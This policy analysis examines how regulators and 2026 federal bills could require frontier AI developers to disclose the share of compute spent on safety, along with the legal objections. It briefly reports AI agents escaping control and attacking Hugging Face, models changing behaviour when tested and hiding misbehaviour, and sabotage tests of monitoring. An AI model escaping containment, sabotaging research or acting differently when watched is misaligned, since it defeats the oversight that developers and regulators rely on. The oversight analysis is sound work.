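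The EU and the federal government can collect allocation data, but they mostly have to keep it confidential. Because New York's act uses the word "publication", the state could require developers to put the percentages on their websites, subject to the act's protection of trade secrets. If the office preferred, it could start with confidential reports and publish averages later.

The main legal risk is that a court would find that the rule makes policy choices that belong to the legislature. New York's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking for that reason in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A developer could argue that deciding to measure how companies divide their research is also a policy choice, particularly as legislators considered compute cost at length and never asked for allocation data. The office would have a good answer, because the legislature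 explicitly let it add reporting requirements, whereas the health council had relied on a very general mandate. A rule requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety would be far more vulnerable than one requiring them to report the share.

A new state rule on research compute might also prompt a lawsuit from the federal government. Davis Polk points to President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which includes potential lawsuits against states.

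The office could also ask for compute figures in the disclosure statement, but a developer could reasonably object that they don't belong in a document about names, addresses and owners.

### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department conducts these studies, and in January 2024 it used the power to survey AI developers. A rule it proposed later that year would have turned the survey into quarterly reports.

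The department doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing. It has to define the survey's scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data, which would be easy to show for compute allocation. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison more seriously.

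The department could show relevance by again citing the military's need for reliable models. It would want to know how much research capacity goes into making them reliable, just as it might ask a missile supplier how many engineers work on testing. A court would probably defer to this reasoning because the law gives the president wide discretion.

The survey power has practical weaknesses. It is one of the act's temporary provisions, which lapse unless Congress renews them. The answers are confidential, so the public would get at most a general summary. A survey also normally collects answers only once. To collect them every quarter, the department would need another rule like the one it failed to finish, and the president has so far preferred voluntary arrangements with developers.

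### The FTC's special reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has an even more suitable power. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their organization, business, conduct, practices and management, which easily covers how a company uses its chips. The FTC can order these reports for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

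The Supreme Court interpreted such powers broadly in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned reports the FTC had demanded from salt producers. It held that an agency could seek information even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", provided that the agency had authority over the subject, the demand was clear enough, and the information was reasonably relevant. To justify asking what share of compute a developer devotes to safety, the FTC could cite competition for scarce chips or consumers' reliance on developers' safety claims.

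The FTC has already used its power to demand information from companies to study compute. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the staff report published a year later, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and warned that the deals could affect other companies' access to computing resources. The study covered how developers obtained compute, so the FTC would need to ask new questions to find out how they used it.

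In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm. That information is closer to safety work, but it covers only one type of product.

Two older FTC programs are better models for allocation data. For decades the FTC has required the largest cigarette makers to break down their yearly spending on advertising and promotion by type, and has published industry totals without revealing each company's figures. In the 1970s it also ordered several hundred large manufacturers to divide their sales, costs and research spending by line of business. Many sued, arguing among other things that they would have to split shared costs more or less arbitrarily, but a federal appeals court upheld the orders in 1978. AI developers would face a similar problem in splitting work that improves both safety and capabilities.

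The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so it would probably combine the companies' answers, as it does for cigarette companies. With only five or six frontier developers, even an average could reveal a lot about individual companies. If all but one had published their shares, anyone could use the average to calculate the remaining share. Federal paperwork rules also require White House approval before an agency sends identical questions to ten or more companies, but nine orders would cover the leading American developers.

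### Which routes are strongest?

This ranking applies to a request for a full breakdown of compute by purpose, including research unrelated to any released model.

| Rank | Route | What has to happen first | Who would see the answer | One-off or regular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FTC orders under section 6(b) | A vote by the FTC's commissioners | FTC, and the public in combined form | Either |
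| 2 | Defense Production Act survey | A national defense purpose | Federal officials | One-off, unless a new rule makes it regular |
| 3 | New York regulation | A proposed rule and public comments | The office, or the public if the rule requires it | Regular |
| 4 | EU request under Article 91 | A stated purpose linked to compliance | European Commission | One-off, but repeatable |
| 5 | State attorney general's subpoena or lawsuit | A suspected violation | Attorney general, and perhaps the public at trial | One-off |
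| 6 | EU evaluation under Article 92 | Insufficient answers or a systemic risk | European Commission and its experts | One-off |

The FTC's power ranks first because it covers the whole business and doesn't depend on a particular model or a violation. The Defense Production Act is nearly as broad but requires a link to defense. New York's power comes next because, although untested, its wording suits a request for allocation data better than the EU's does. For a narrower request about a particular model's safeguards, Article 91 would be at least as strong as New York's rulemaking power. Binding commitments under Article 93 are unranked because the Commission can't force a company to offer them, but they could produce a regular series of data on terms the two sides agreed.

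The strength of a regulator's legal powers is a poor predictor of whether it will be the first to ask for allocation data. The two federal agencies answer to an administration that is reluctant to regulate AI developers. The AI Office is already sending developers questions and could add a few about compute to its next letter. New York is more likely to collect the data regularly, if its new office chooses to write the rule.

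## What would the federal bills of 2026 add?

The two main House bills on frontier AI would not make developers report how they divide their compute. The more detailed one, the FRONTIER Act, would let licensed outside verifiers examine the largest companies' records, which could show how many chips go to controlling risks. It would also stop states from adding their own disclosure rules. Congress had not enacted either bill by late November 2026, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

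### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four cosponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill supplies the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the pair released earlier.

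The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these developers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
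| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly audit, summaries of internal-use risks and a disclosure statement |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also a licensed verifier |

The spending test counts money for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company treats it in its accounts. The made-up developer uses 60,000 of its chips for its final training run and research, including safety research. At $2 per chip-hour, they cost:

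60,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.05 billion a year

The developer's spending on chips alone would therefore meet the $1 billion test within a year. After three such years, the developer would have spent about $3.2 billion and earned about $2.1 billion, which would make it a large frontier developer but not a very large one.

If a developer moved chips from other research to safety, the total would stay the same, because both kinds of work count toward it. The developer also wouldn't have to report the total. It would only have to know that it had passed the threshold.

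The test would require a company near a threshold to separate the compute cost of serving customers from that of R&D, because serving customers is not on the list of activities. The company would not have to disclose the calculation, and the leading companies are too far above the thresholds to need one. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was nearly $19 billion, and most of its compute spending goes to R&D.

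*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes the argument that tying the rules to research spending spares smaller companies from red tape. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the spending test because it should catch labs that spend heavily and earn little. Its example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company worth $32 billion with only about 320 words on its website. However, a company must meet both the spending test and a revenue test to count as large. Unless SSI and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue over three years, it would be in the lowest tier and would not have to give the government summaries of its internal use.

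The bill would handle a company that stops selling better than the state laws do. The made-up developer would leave California's upper tier after one calendar year without revenue, but under the federal bill it would remain a large frontier developer for about three years. Its last month of sales, about $58 million, would alone keep it above the $50 million threshold until that month left the 36-month window.

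### What developers would tell the Commerce Department

Most of the bill's reporting duties resemble those in California and New York, but its rule on internal use is somewhat broader. A developer's framework would have to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides "whether to internally utilize" a model. California's SB 53 covers only a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, while the federal wording would include a model given to just a few researchers. The federal wording also omits "extensively", the only word in SB 53 that gives developers a reason to measure their AI labor.

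Large frontier developers would send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the department accepts. As in the states, the summary would not have to include figures.

The bill would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review every report from a developer, including the summaries, which California doesn't have to review. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. Developers could redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, so the government would still see any compute figure a company redacted from its framework.

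The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a power no California official has. One required topic is the internal governance that ensures a company carries out its framework, so the rules could plausibly make companies state how much compute their risk managers get.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' earlier draft allowed 15 days. The definition of an incident is broader than California's because loss of control of a frontier model counts even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report its agents' escape and their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers would also have to state whether the incident was associated with internal use,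 and the Under Secretary could require additional information by regulation, such as the number of chips the agents had taken over.

That attack has already affected the debate on the bill. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and have a committee work through the bill in September.

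None of the other documents would contain a compute figure. The transparency report and the disclosure statement would be much like New York's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Under Secretary would maintain a public registry of the developers that file a disclosure statement. The public could use it to see which companies had spent at least $1 billion in three years, but not how much more they had spent or what they had spent it on.

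### Could a verifier examine resources?

Very large frontier developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. It would report to the Under Secretary and the company at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes would be enough.

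The company would have to give the verifier any records, systems, staff and other information "reasonably necessary" for this work, which should include some information about resources. Suppose the made-up developer grows tenfold, becomes a very large frontier developer, and now runs coding agents on 100,000 chips and the system that monitors them on 5,000. A verifier could hardly decide whether the monitoring was adequate without knowing how many agents there were and how much of their work the system could check. Records from the software that assigns jobs to chips would help answer both questions.

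If the company then doubled the number of agents without adding monitoring, the verifier could call this a deficiency and recommend more chips for the monitoring system. It would have good reason to do so in writing, because a verifier can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out.

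As with an EU request under Article 91, a verifier would have more trouble justifying questions about the developer's other 35,000 safety chips, most of which are used for research on future models. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a company could defend thin monitoring by pointing to how useful its agents were.

At its present size, the made-up developer would not need a verifier. Like every large frontier developer, it would need a yearly audit, but only of whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would have access to records similar to the verifier's but less reason to look at compute, unless the framework promised a certain amount of it. The audit report would have to assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for the framework, and an auditor could conclude that staff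 who lacked chips were not empowered.

The public would get a redacted version of a verifier's report, probably without compute figures, which a company could call trade secrets. The Under Secretary could read the full report and request the supporting materials.

The bill also offers a more direct way to get allocation data. About a month after each assessment, the company must send the Under Secretary its own report, including any "additional information" that the Under Secretary requires by regulation, which could include a table of compute by purpose. This power would resemble New York's power to add reporting requirements, but would cover only the very large companies. Those companies could argue that the additional information must relate to the assessment, so it would be safer to require the narrower figures on agents and monitoring than a full breakdown.

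The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could apply to internal use and to "particular purposes", so the government could in principle forbid using a model for AI research while allowing other uses. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The federal government would have no other way to restrict a developer's models because of such a risk, but it could still request information through the FTC's special reports and the Defense Production Act's surveys.

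### Reports on AI that can automate AI research

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on 25 June 2026. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce with no cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has no compute threshold of its own. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models it covers, giving particular weight to their capabilities. Developers would have seven days to report certain events and capabilities. These include evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

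IFP found this kind of disclosure missing from the state laws. The requirement would apply whether a company had released the model or used it only internally. But the word "unprompted" could defeat much of its purpose. When an agent speeds up a training run because a manager told it to, it has been prompted. On a literal reading, most AI labor would never trigger a report. The sponsor may have meant a model that finds an improvement without detailed instructions, and the Secretary could adopt that reading in the guidelines the bill requires.

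Even on the broader reading, the trigger depends on what a model can do, not on how much work it does. A company running ten research agents could send the same report as one running 100,000. The leading developers' models already speed up AI research, so each company would probably have to report soon after the Secretary designated its models. Later reports would add information only if a new model could do more or the company learned something important.

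The Secretary could fill some of this gap. The bill lets the Secretary decide what else the reports must contain and add, by regulation, new kinds of reportable events that relate to serious harm. A rule could require companies to estimate the share of their research done by AI, or to report when the compute used by research agents doubles. The Secretary could also subpoena records to check whether a company should have sent a report, and records of agents' work would be relevant. A company that broke the law could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

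Federal, state and local authorities could not use a company's reports to regulate it or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a threat to national security or public safety. An agency that wanted to limit automated research would therefore have to show that it was responding to such a threat, or get its data elsewhere. The reports would be exempt from public-records laws, although the Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders about them.

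### The Senate draft and the second House plan

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill in September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators could introduce it as early as the following week. The bill still had no published text on 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters' account of the terms.

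The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

None of the reported terms would require developers to disclose compute or AI labor. A duty of care could reveal some figures indirectly if a company had to prove it had met the duty. The number of chips it used to test a model would be relevant evidence, as would a decision to take chips away from the testers. But this evidence would come out case by case, perhaps only after a disaster.

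On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate to ask for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They wanted evaluators to examine AI development as well as finished models. This could include examining how a company uses its research agents, but the groups did not ask for compute data in the letter.

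The second House plan, the SAFE AI Act, is closer to what these groups wanted. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers. It would also provide for outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

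The announcement doesn't mention compute or the division of research between safety and capabilities. But the sponsors (Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) have published only an outline and are still asking experts for suggestions. Adding an item to an unfinished bill is easier than amending one that has been through months of negotiation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic's June 2026 framework for legislation, like the FRONTIER Act, uses research spending as a threshold. In both, the threshold itself does not require a company to report how it divides that spending.

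In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither provision would reveal how a company uses its chips. An evaluator might still ask, but without licensing, officials would have less control over whether evaluators were independent enough to press for an answer.

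The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that appears to be OpenAI's blueprint. The proposal's main element is a requirement that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. It also questions the plan to build a private industry of assessors because, with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

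Officials would learn from a test before release what a model can do, but not how much compute the company used for safety. Such a test also seems poorly suited to a model that does research inside the company and is never released to customers.

### What would happen to state laws?

| Proposal | Effect on state frontier AI laws | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Blocks state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In House committees since July |
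| AI Incident Reporting Act | Leaves them in place | In a House committee since June |
| Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves states free to go further | Outline published in November |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Overrides some state laws | Anthropic promised in October to rewrite this part |

Federal law can "preempt" state law, so that states can no longer enforce rules on the same subject. The White House believes states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office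 cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, which analyzes AI law, called that draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its preemption has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. Despite the word "new," this probably covers laws already in force, because the ban on enforcement would make little sense if it applied only to future laws. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive, since it isn't in any of the three areas.

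If the FRONTIER Act passed, New York would probably lose its power to require reports on compute allocation. The bill defines risk transparency to include disclosing the "practices" a developer uses to manage catastrophic risks, and giving chips to a safety team is such a practice. New York could describe its rule as economic reporting, but the RAISE Act lets the state add requirements only for safety and transparency. Regular reports on the share of compute that goes to safety would then depend largely on whether the Under Secretary required them.

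The California bill to cap the compute that companies use for self-improving AI might survive the FRONTIER Act, because a cap isn't a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. But the act could stop the state from collecting the figures it would need to enforce the cap.

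## Who has proposed disclosing the share of compute spent on safety, and what are the objections?

Few people have proposed a law that would make companies disclose the share of compute they spend on safety. Most proposals about compute allocation aim to track how much AI research is now done by AI systems, so they divide compute by stage of training or by who designed an experiment. The legislative plan that comes closest to asking for a safety share is from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Dean and Larsen's pacing paper proposes that companies publish the share of compute spent on every type of work, including safety. Other proposals would set a minimum for safety spending or subsidize it.

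### Figures for tracking automated research

Several current proposals draw on CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop. It lists indicators of how far companies have automated their research. One is how a company divides its R&D spending among staff, AI tools, AI agents, data and compute. Another is how it divides compute between experiments designed mainly by people and those designed mainly by AI, which could show how much managers trust AI agents to decide what to study. A company could report both without revealing anything about safety. CSET marked the indicators that seemed especially valuable or especially easy to collect, and it did not mark the division of spending as either.

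IFP based its August 2026 list partly on this work, and IFP fellow Saif Khan co-wrote the CSET report. IFP keeps the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments and adds a breakdown of each company's compute by task. The tasks are pre-training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, other late-stage training, R&D other than training, and serving customers. The made-up developer's safety research would be spread across several of these tasks and mixed with capabilities research, so moving chips between the two might not change any of the figures.

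IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily, with encouragement from their own employees and from industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. It opposes a legal mandate but gives little reason beyond its view that mandates for public disclosure should focus on how companies manage risk. Elsewhere it says near-term policies should cost little if the risks turn out to be small and should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse. Those criteria may explain its caution, but IFP doesn't apply them to this question.

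CSET discusses the objections to mandatory disclosure in more detail. Some workshop participants with government experience said that AI companies had been willing to share information informally with agencies. Strict legal requirements could give lawyers more say over what the companies share, and could lock in a list of metrics that soon goes out of date. The participants disagreed about whether disclosure should be mandatory. CSET keeps mandatory disclosure as an option, perhaps with detailed figures for the government and more general ones for the public.

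IFP's opposition to a mandate is in some tension with another of its recommendations. It wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, to write guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress, including on "the appropriate resource allocation between capability research" and work on monitoring, control and alignment. CAISI could write such a guideline today, but it could check compliance only if companies volunteered the figures or another agency demanded them.

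Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, go further than IFP on compute. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on several metrics, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, and they consider the distribution of compute a promising candidate. They divide compute into seven uses: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference (such as research agents) and external deployment. Evaluation includes some safety work, but no category is just for safety. They also propose counting researchers by team, which would separate safety staff from others.

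They expect companies to find the compute figures fairly easy to produce, since companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. Sorting the compute by purpose is harder, so they suggest software that labels each job on a cluster and a second program that labels the logs of AI agents in the same way.

### ARI's quarterly filings

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, would make reports on automated research mandatory. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The made-up developer's final run cost about $175 million, so it would qualify. The blueprint has no revenue test, so the developer would still qualify if it stopped serving customers.

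The filings follow the pattern of the reports that public companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The filings would include:

- the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight
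- the rate at which people check the AI systems' work, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined
- the state of human review, judged against a set test of meaningful oversight
- the company's own estimates, such as the hours of human research that the AI's work was equivalent to, as a supplement
- after a material change, measures of the gain in automation and any steps that the company's safety framework required in response

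The oversight test covers whether people can and do step in before the company uses an AI system's output, whether the volume and speed of the work leave time for checking, whether supervisors have enough information, and whether the review gives people real control over decisions.

Whether the first item amounts to a safety share depends on whether the developer reports autonomous work as a share of each category's compute or of all its compute. Suppose agents working on their own use 1,000 of the made-up developer's 4,000 safety chips and 10,000 of its 46,000 other research chips. As shares of each category, the developer would report 25% for safety and about 22% for other research. It would still report 25% for safety if it cut its safety research in half, including the agents' work. As shares of all its compute, it would report 1% and 10%, and the same cut would lower the safety figure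 to 0.5%.

Only the second version would show how the company divides its AI labor between safety and other research, and even that version would omit the 3,000 safety chips that run experiments under human direction. ARI would let the regulator set the measurement rules, so the regulator could choose the second version and perhaps also ask for each category's total.

The filings would be confidential, but ARI would require public summaries for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, because it considers that category less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the others. Outsiders might therefore learn how much autonomous safety work a company did, but they would have no figure for its autonomous capabilities work to compare it with. The government would also publish reports that combine all the companies' data.

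In October the press covered an ARI proposal along the same lines, which would require major developers to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). This would measure AI labor, but not how much of it goes to safety. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, connects the proposal to a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, that is shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

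### Daily figures for everyone

A proposal on an online forum would have every leading lab publish audited daily figures for its compute spending, broken down at least into training and inference. The argument is that the first lab to reach human-level AI would secretly use as much compute as it could to make its lead permanent. If rivals could see each other's figures, they would notice a sudden increase and raise the alarm. Total spending is also easier to define than "risk", and heavy fines and criminal penalties for executives would discourage underreporting.

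The hypothetical developer would publish a total of 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The figures would show a large new training run almost immediately, something no current law does. But they could easily fail to show a sudden expansion of automated research, because research agents run on inference. If the developer closed its public service and gave those 40,000 chips to research agents, its inference total might stay the same. The further breakdown would have to separate internal use from customers' use, as Chan and colleagues' version does. It would also need a separate figure for safety, which the proposal doesn't mention.

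### Minimum spending and tax credits

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. The made-up developer uses 60,000 chips for R&D, so a third would be 20,000, five times as many as its safety research uses now. Anthropic estimated that safety research used 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, a share that would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third. These comparisons are rough because budgets include salaries as well as compute, and ethical use covers more than safety.

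A legal minimum for safety compute would require more of developers than any of the reporting proposals, because enforcing it would need regular disclosure to the government. None of the 2026 federal bills described above includes such a minimum. The proposed California cap on self-improving AI wouldn't create one either, because a company could comply by shifting chips to serving customers, without adding any to safety.

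The best-known company pledge of a specific share of compute for safety is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%. Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the compute. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Haykel presents ARI's plan for a voluntary 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish the findings and maintain a public safety framework. The developer would then report its safety research spending, in dollars, to the tax authorities each year. The public would see the findings but not necessarily the amount spent, since tax returns are confidential.

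The incentive might be small. In Haykel's example, a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research can exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that saves $2.1 million, about 5% of the research cost. An ordinary tax credit of the same amount would save the full $10 million.

### Which objections apply to confidential reports too?

The objections to disclosing a safety share depend partly on who would see it.

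| Objection | Publication | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would learn trade secrets | Applies | Applies only if the data leaks |
| The law would compel speech | Applies | Applies, but less strongly |
| Spending doesn't measure results | Applies | Applies, though officials can ask for other evidence |
| Companies would relabel their work | Applies | Applies, especially if money or penalties depend on the figure |
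| Companies would share less informally | Applies | Applies |

**Trade secrets.** Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals how a company's resources compare with its competitors' and how productive its research is. They note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024.

A percentage hides the amount spent only while the total is secret. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If at least half went to R&D, and 6% of that went to safety, as in the July week, its safety research used at least about $300 million of compute in three months. A rival could work this out from published figures, but it would not know which techniques the money paid for. The split between pre-training and reinforcement learning would be more useful to a competitor, since it suggests which methods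 are working. Dividing compute into safety, other research and serving customers would therefore reveal less to competitors than the breakdown IFP wants companies to publish.

IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable. It argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical metrics on its list. It also argues that the public interest in individual companies' automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity, except for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies don't know about. Shared technical knowledge does little to ease concerns about disclosing how a company allocates compute, because rivals may understand the technology and still not know the company's priorities. Delaying publication would help more, since competitors would learn little about the next model from a six-month-old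 figure.

American law also gives companies some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that if the government discloses trade secrets submitted under a promise of confidentiality, it may have to compensate the company. The Court rejected the claim for data Monsanto had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. A legislature that wanted to publish the share of compute spent on safety would therefore be wise to say so before companies first report it.

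**Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to require companies to include factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. A count of chip-hours is factual, but a safety share depends on the definition of safety, which is disputed. A developer could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and extremism.

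California or New York could reply that a company publishing a table of chip-hours is disclosing facts about how it used its machines, without taking a position on a public controversy. Companies already tell investors how much they spend on R&D, which also involves judgments about what to include. This reply is stronger if the law defines the categories by activity and lets companies add an explanation, and weaker if companies must declare whether their safety spending is adequate.

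Keeping the reports confidential would not remove the problem entirely. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess their services' risks to children, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential. A requirement to report chip-hours would be easier to defend than the California one, which made businesses give opinions about possible harm and plan how to reduce it.

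Another objection is that the share of compute spent on safety doesn't measure what the research achieves. If better agents let the made-up developer's safety team do the same research on 2,000 chips instead of 4,000, its safety share would fall by half without any loss of safety. The developer could also double the share by running large experiments that taught it nothing. This objection applies especially to a legal minimum, because a company could comply by wasting chips.

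Chan and colleagues would compare AI systems' performance on safety research tasks with their performance on capabilities tasks to find out whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. They would also ask staff on safety and pre-training teams how much AI speeds up their work. To test oversight, they suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled test and measuring how often the company's monitoring catches the sabotage.

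These measures also have problems. Staff can misjudge how much time AI saves them, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. Chan and colleagues also point out that safety may be harder to measure than capabilities because AI systems might hide their misbehavior. A safety share can't replace such tests, but it provides evidence of how much computing power management was willing to give up for safety, which the tests don't measure. Officials who received the share confidentially could also ask for the test results, while the public might see only a percentage.

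**Relabeling.** A company has more reason to stretch the definition of safety when it must meet a minimum or can claim a tax credit. To reach a one-third minimum, the hypothetical developer would have to move 16,000 chips to safety research or relabel existing work that uses that many. The tax credit would also reward relabeling. Its eight qualifying fields include data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration, so a product team studying how people work with a chatbot might qualify. The requirement to publish the research would at least let outsiders judge some of these claims.

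Companies have less reason to exaggerate when their reports are confidential and they have no target to meet. ARI's blueprint would penalize knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure alone, and it would let companies correct honest mistakes. These rules would be better at deterring lies than at stopping companies from counting borderline work as safety, because a company that does so may sincerely believe the work belongs there.

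Chan and colleagues warn that companies might instead understate how much of their research AI does, to avoid government intervention. Under ARI's categories, a company could count agents that test new training methods as "evaluation", and so report more autonomous safety work and less autonomous capabilities work at the same time. An examiner with access to the underlying records, which the blueprint would require companies to keep, might catch this.

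CSET wants to protect informal channels between companies and officials, so its concern about lawyers applies at least as much to confidential filings as to publication. ARI's blueprint partly addresses the related concern about outdated metrics. Under it, Congress would write only the broad categories into law, the regulator could change the details, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

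CSET describes companies' voluntary releases about automated research as patchy, partly because companies have little incentive to collect the data and may consider investors when deciding what to share.

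## What would an amendment have to say?

A law that asked developers only for the share of compute they spend on safety would get answers that nobody could compare. The made-up developer could report anything from 1% to 20% without changing how it uses its chips. An amendment has to specify the unit, the total to divide by, the period, which work qualifies as safety, who reads the figures, and what records developers keep. It also needs a separate measure of AI labor, because compute figures can fail to show it.

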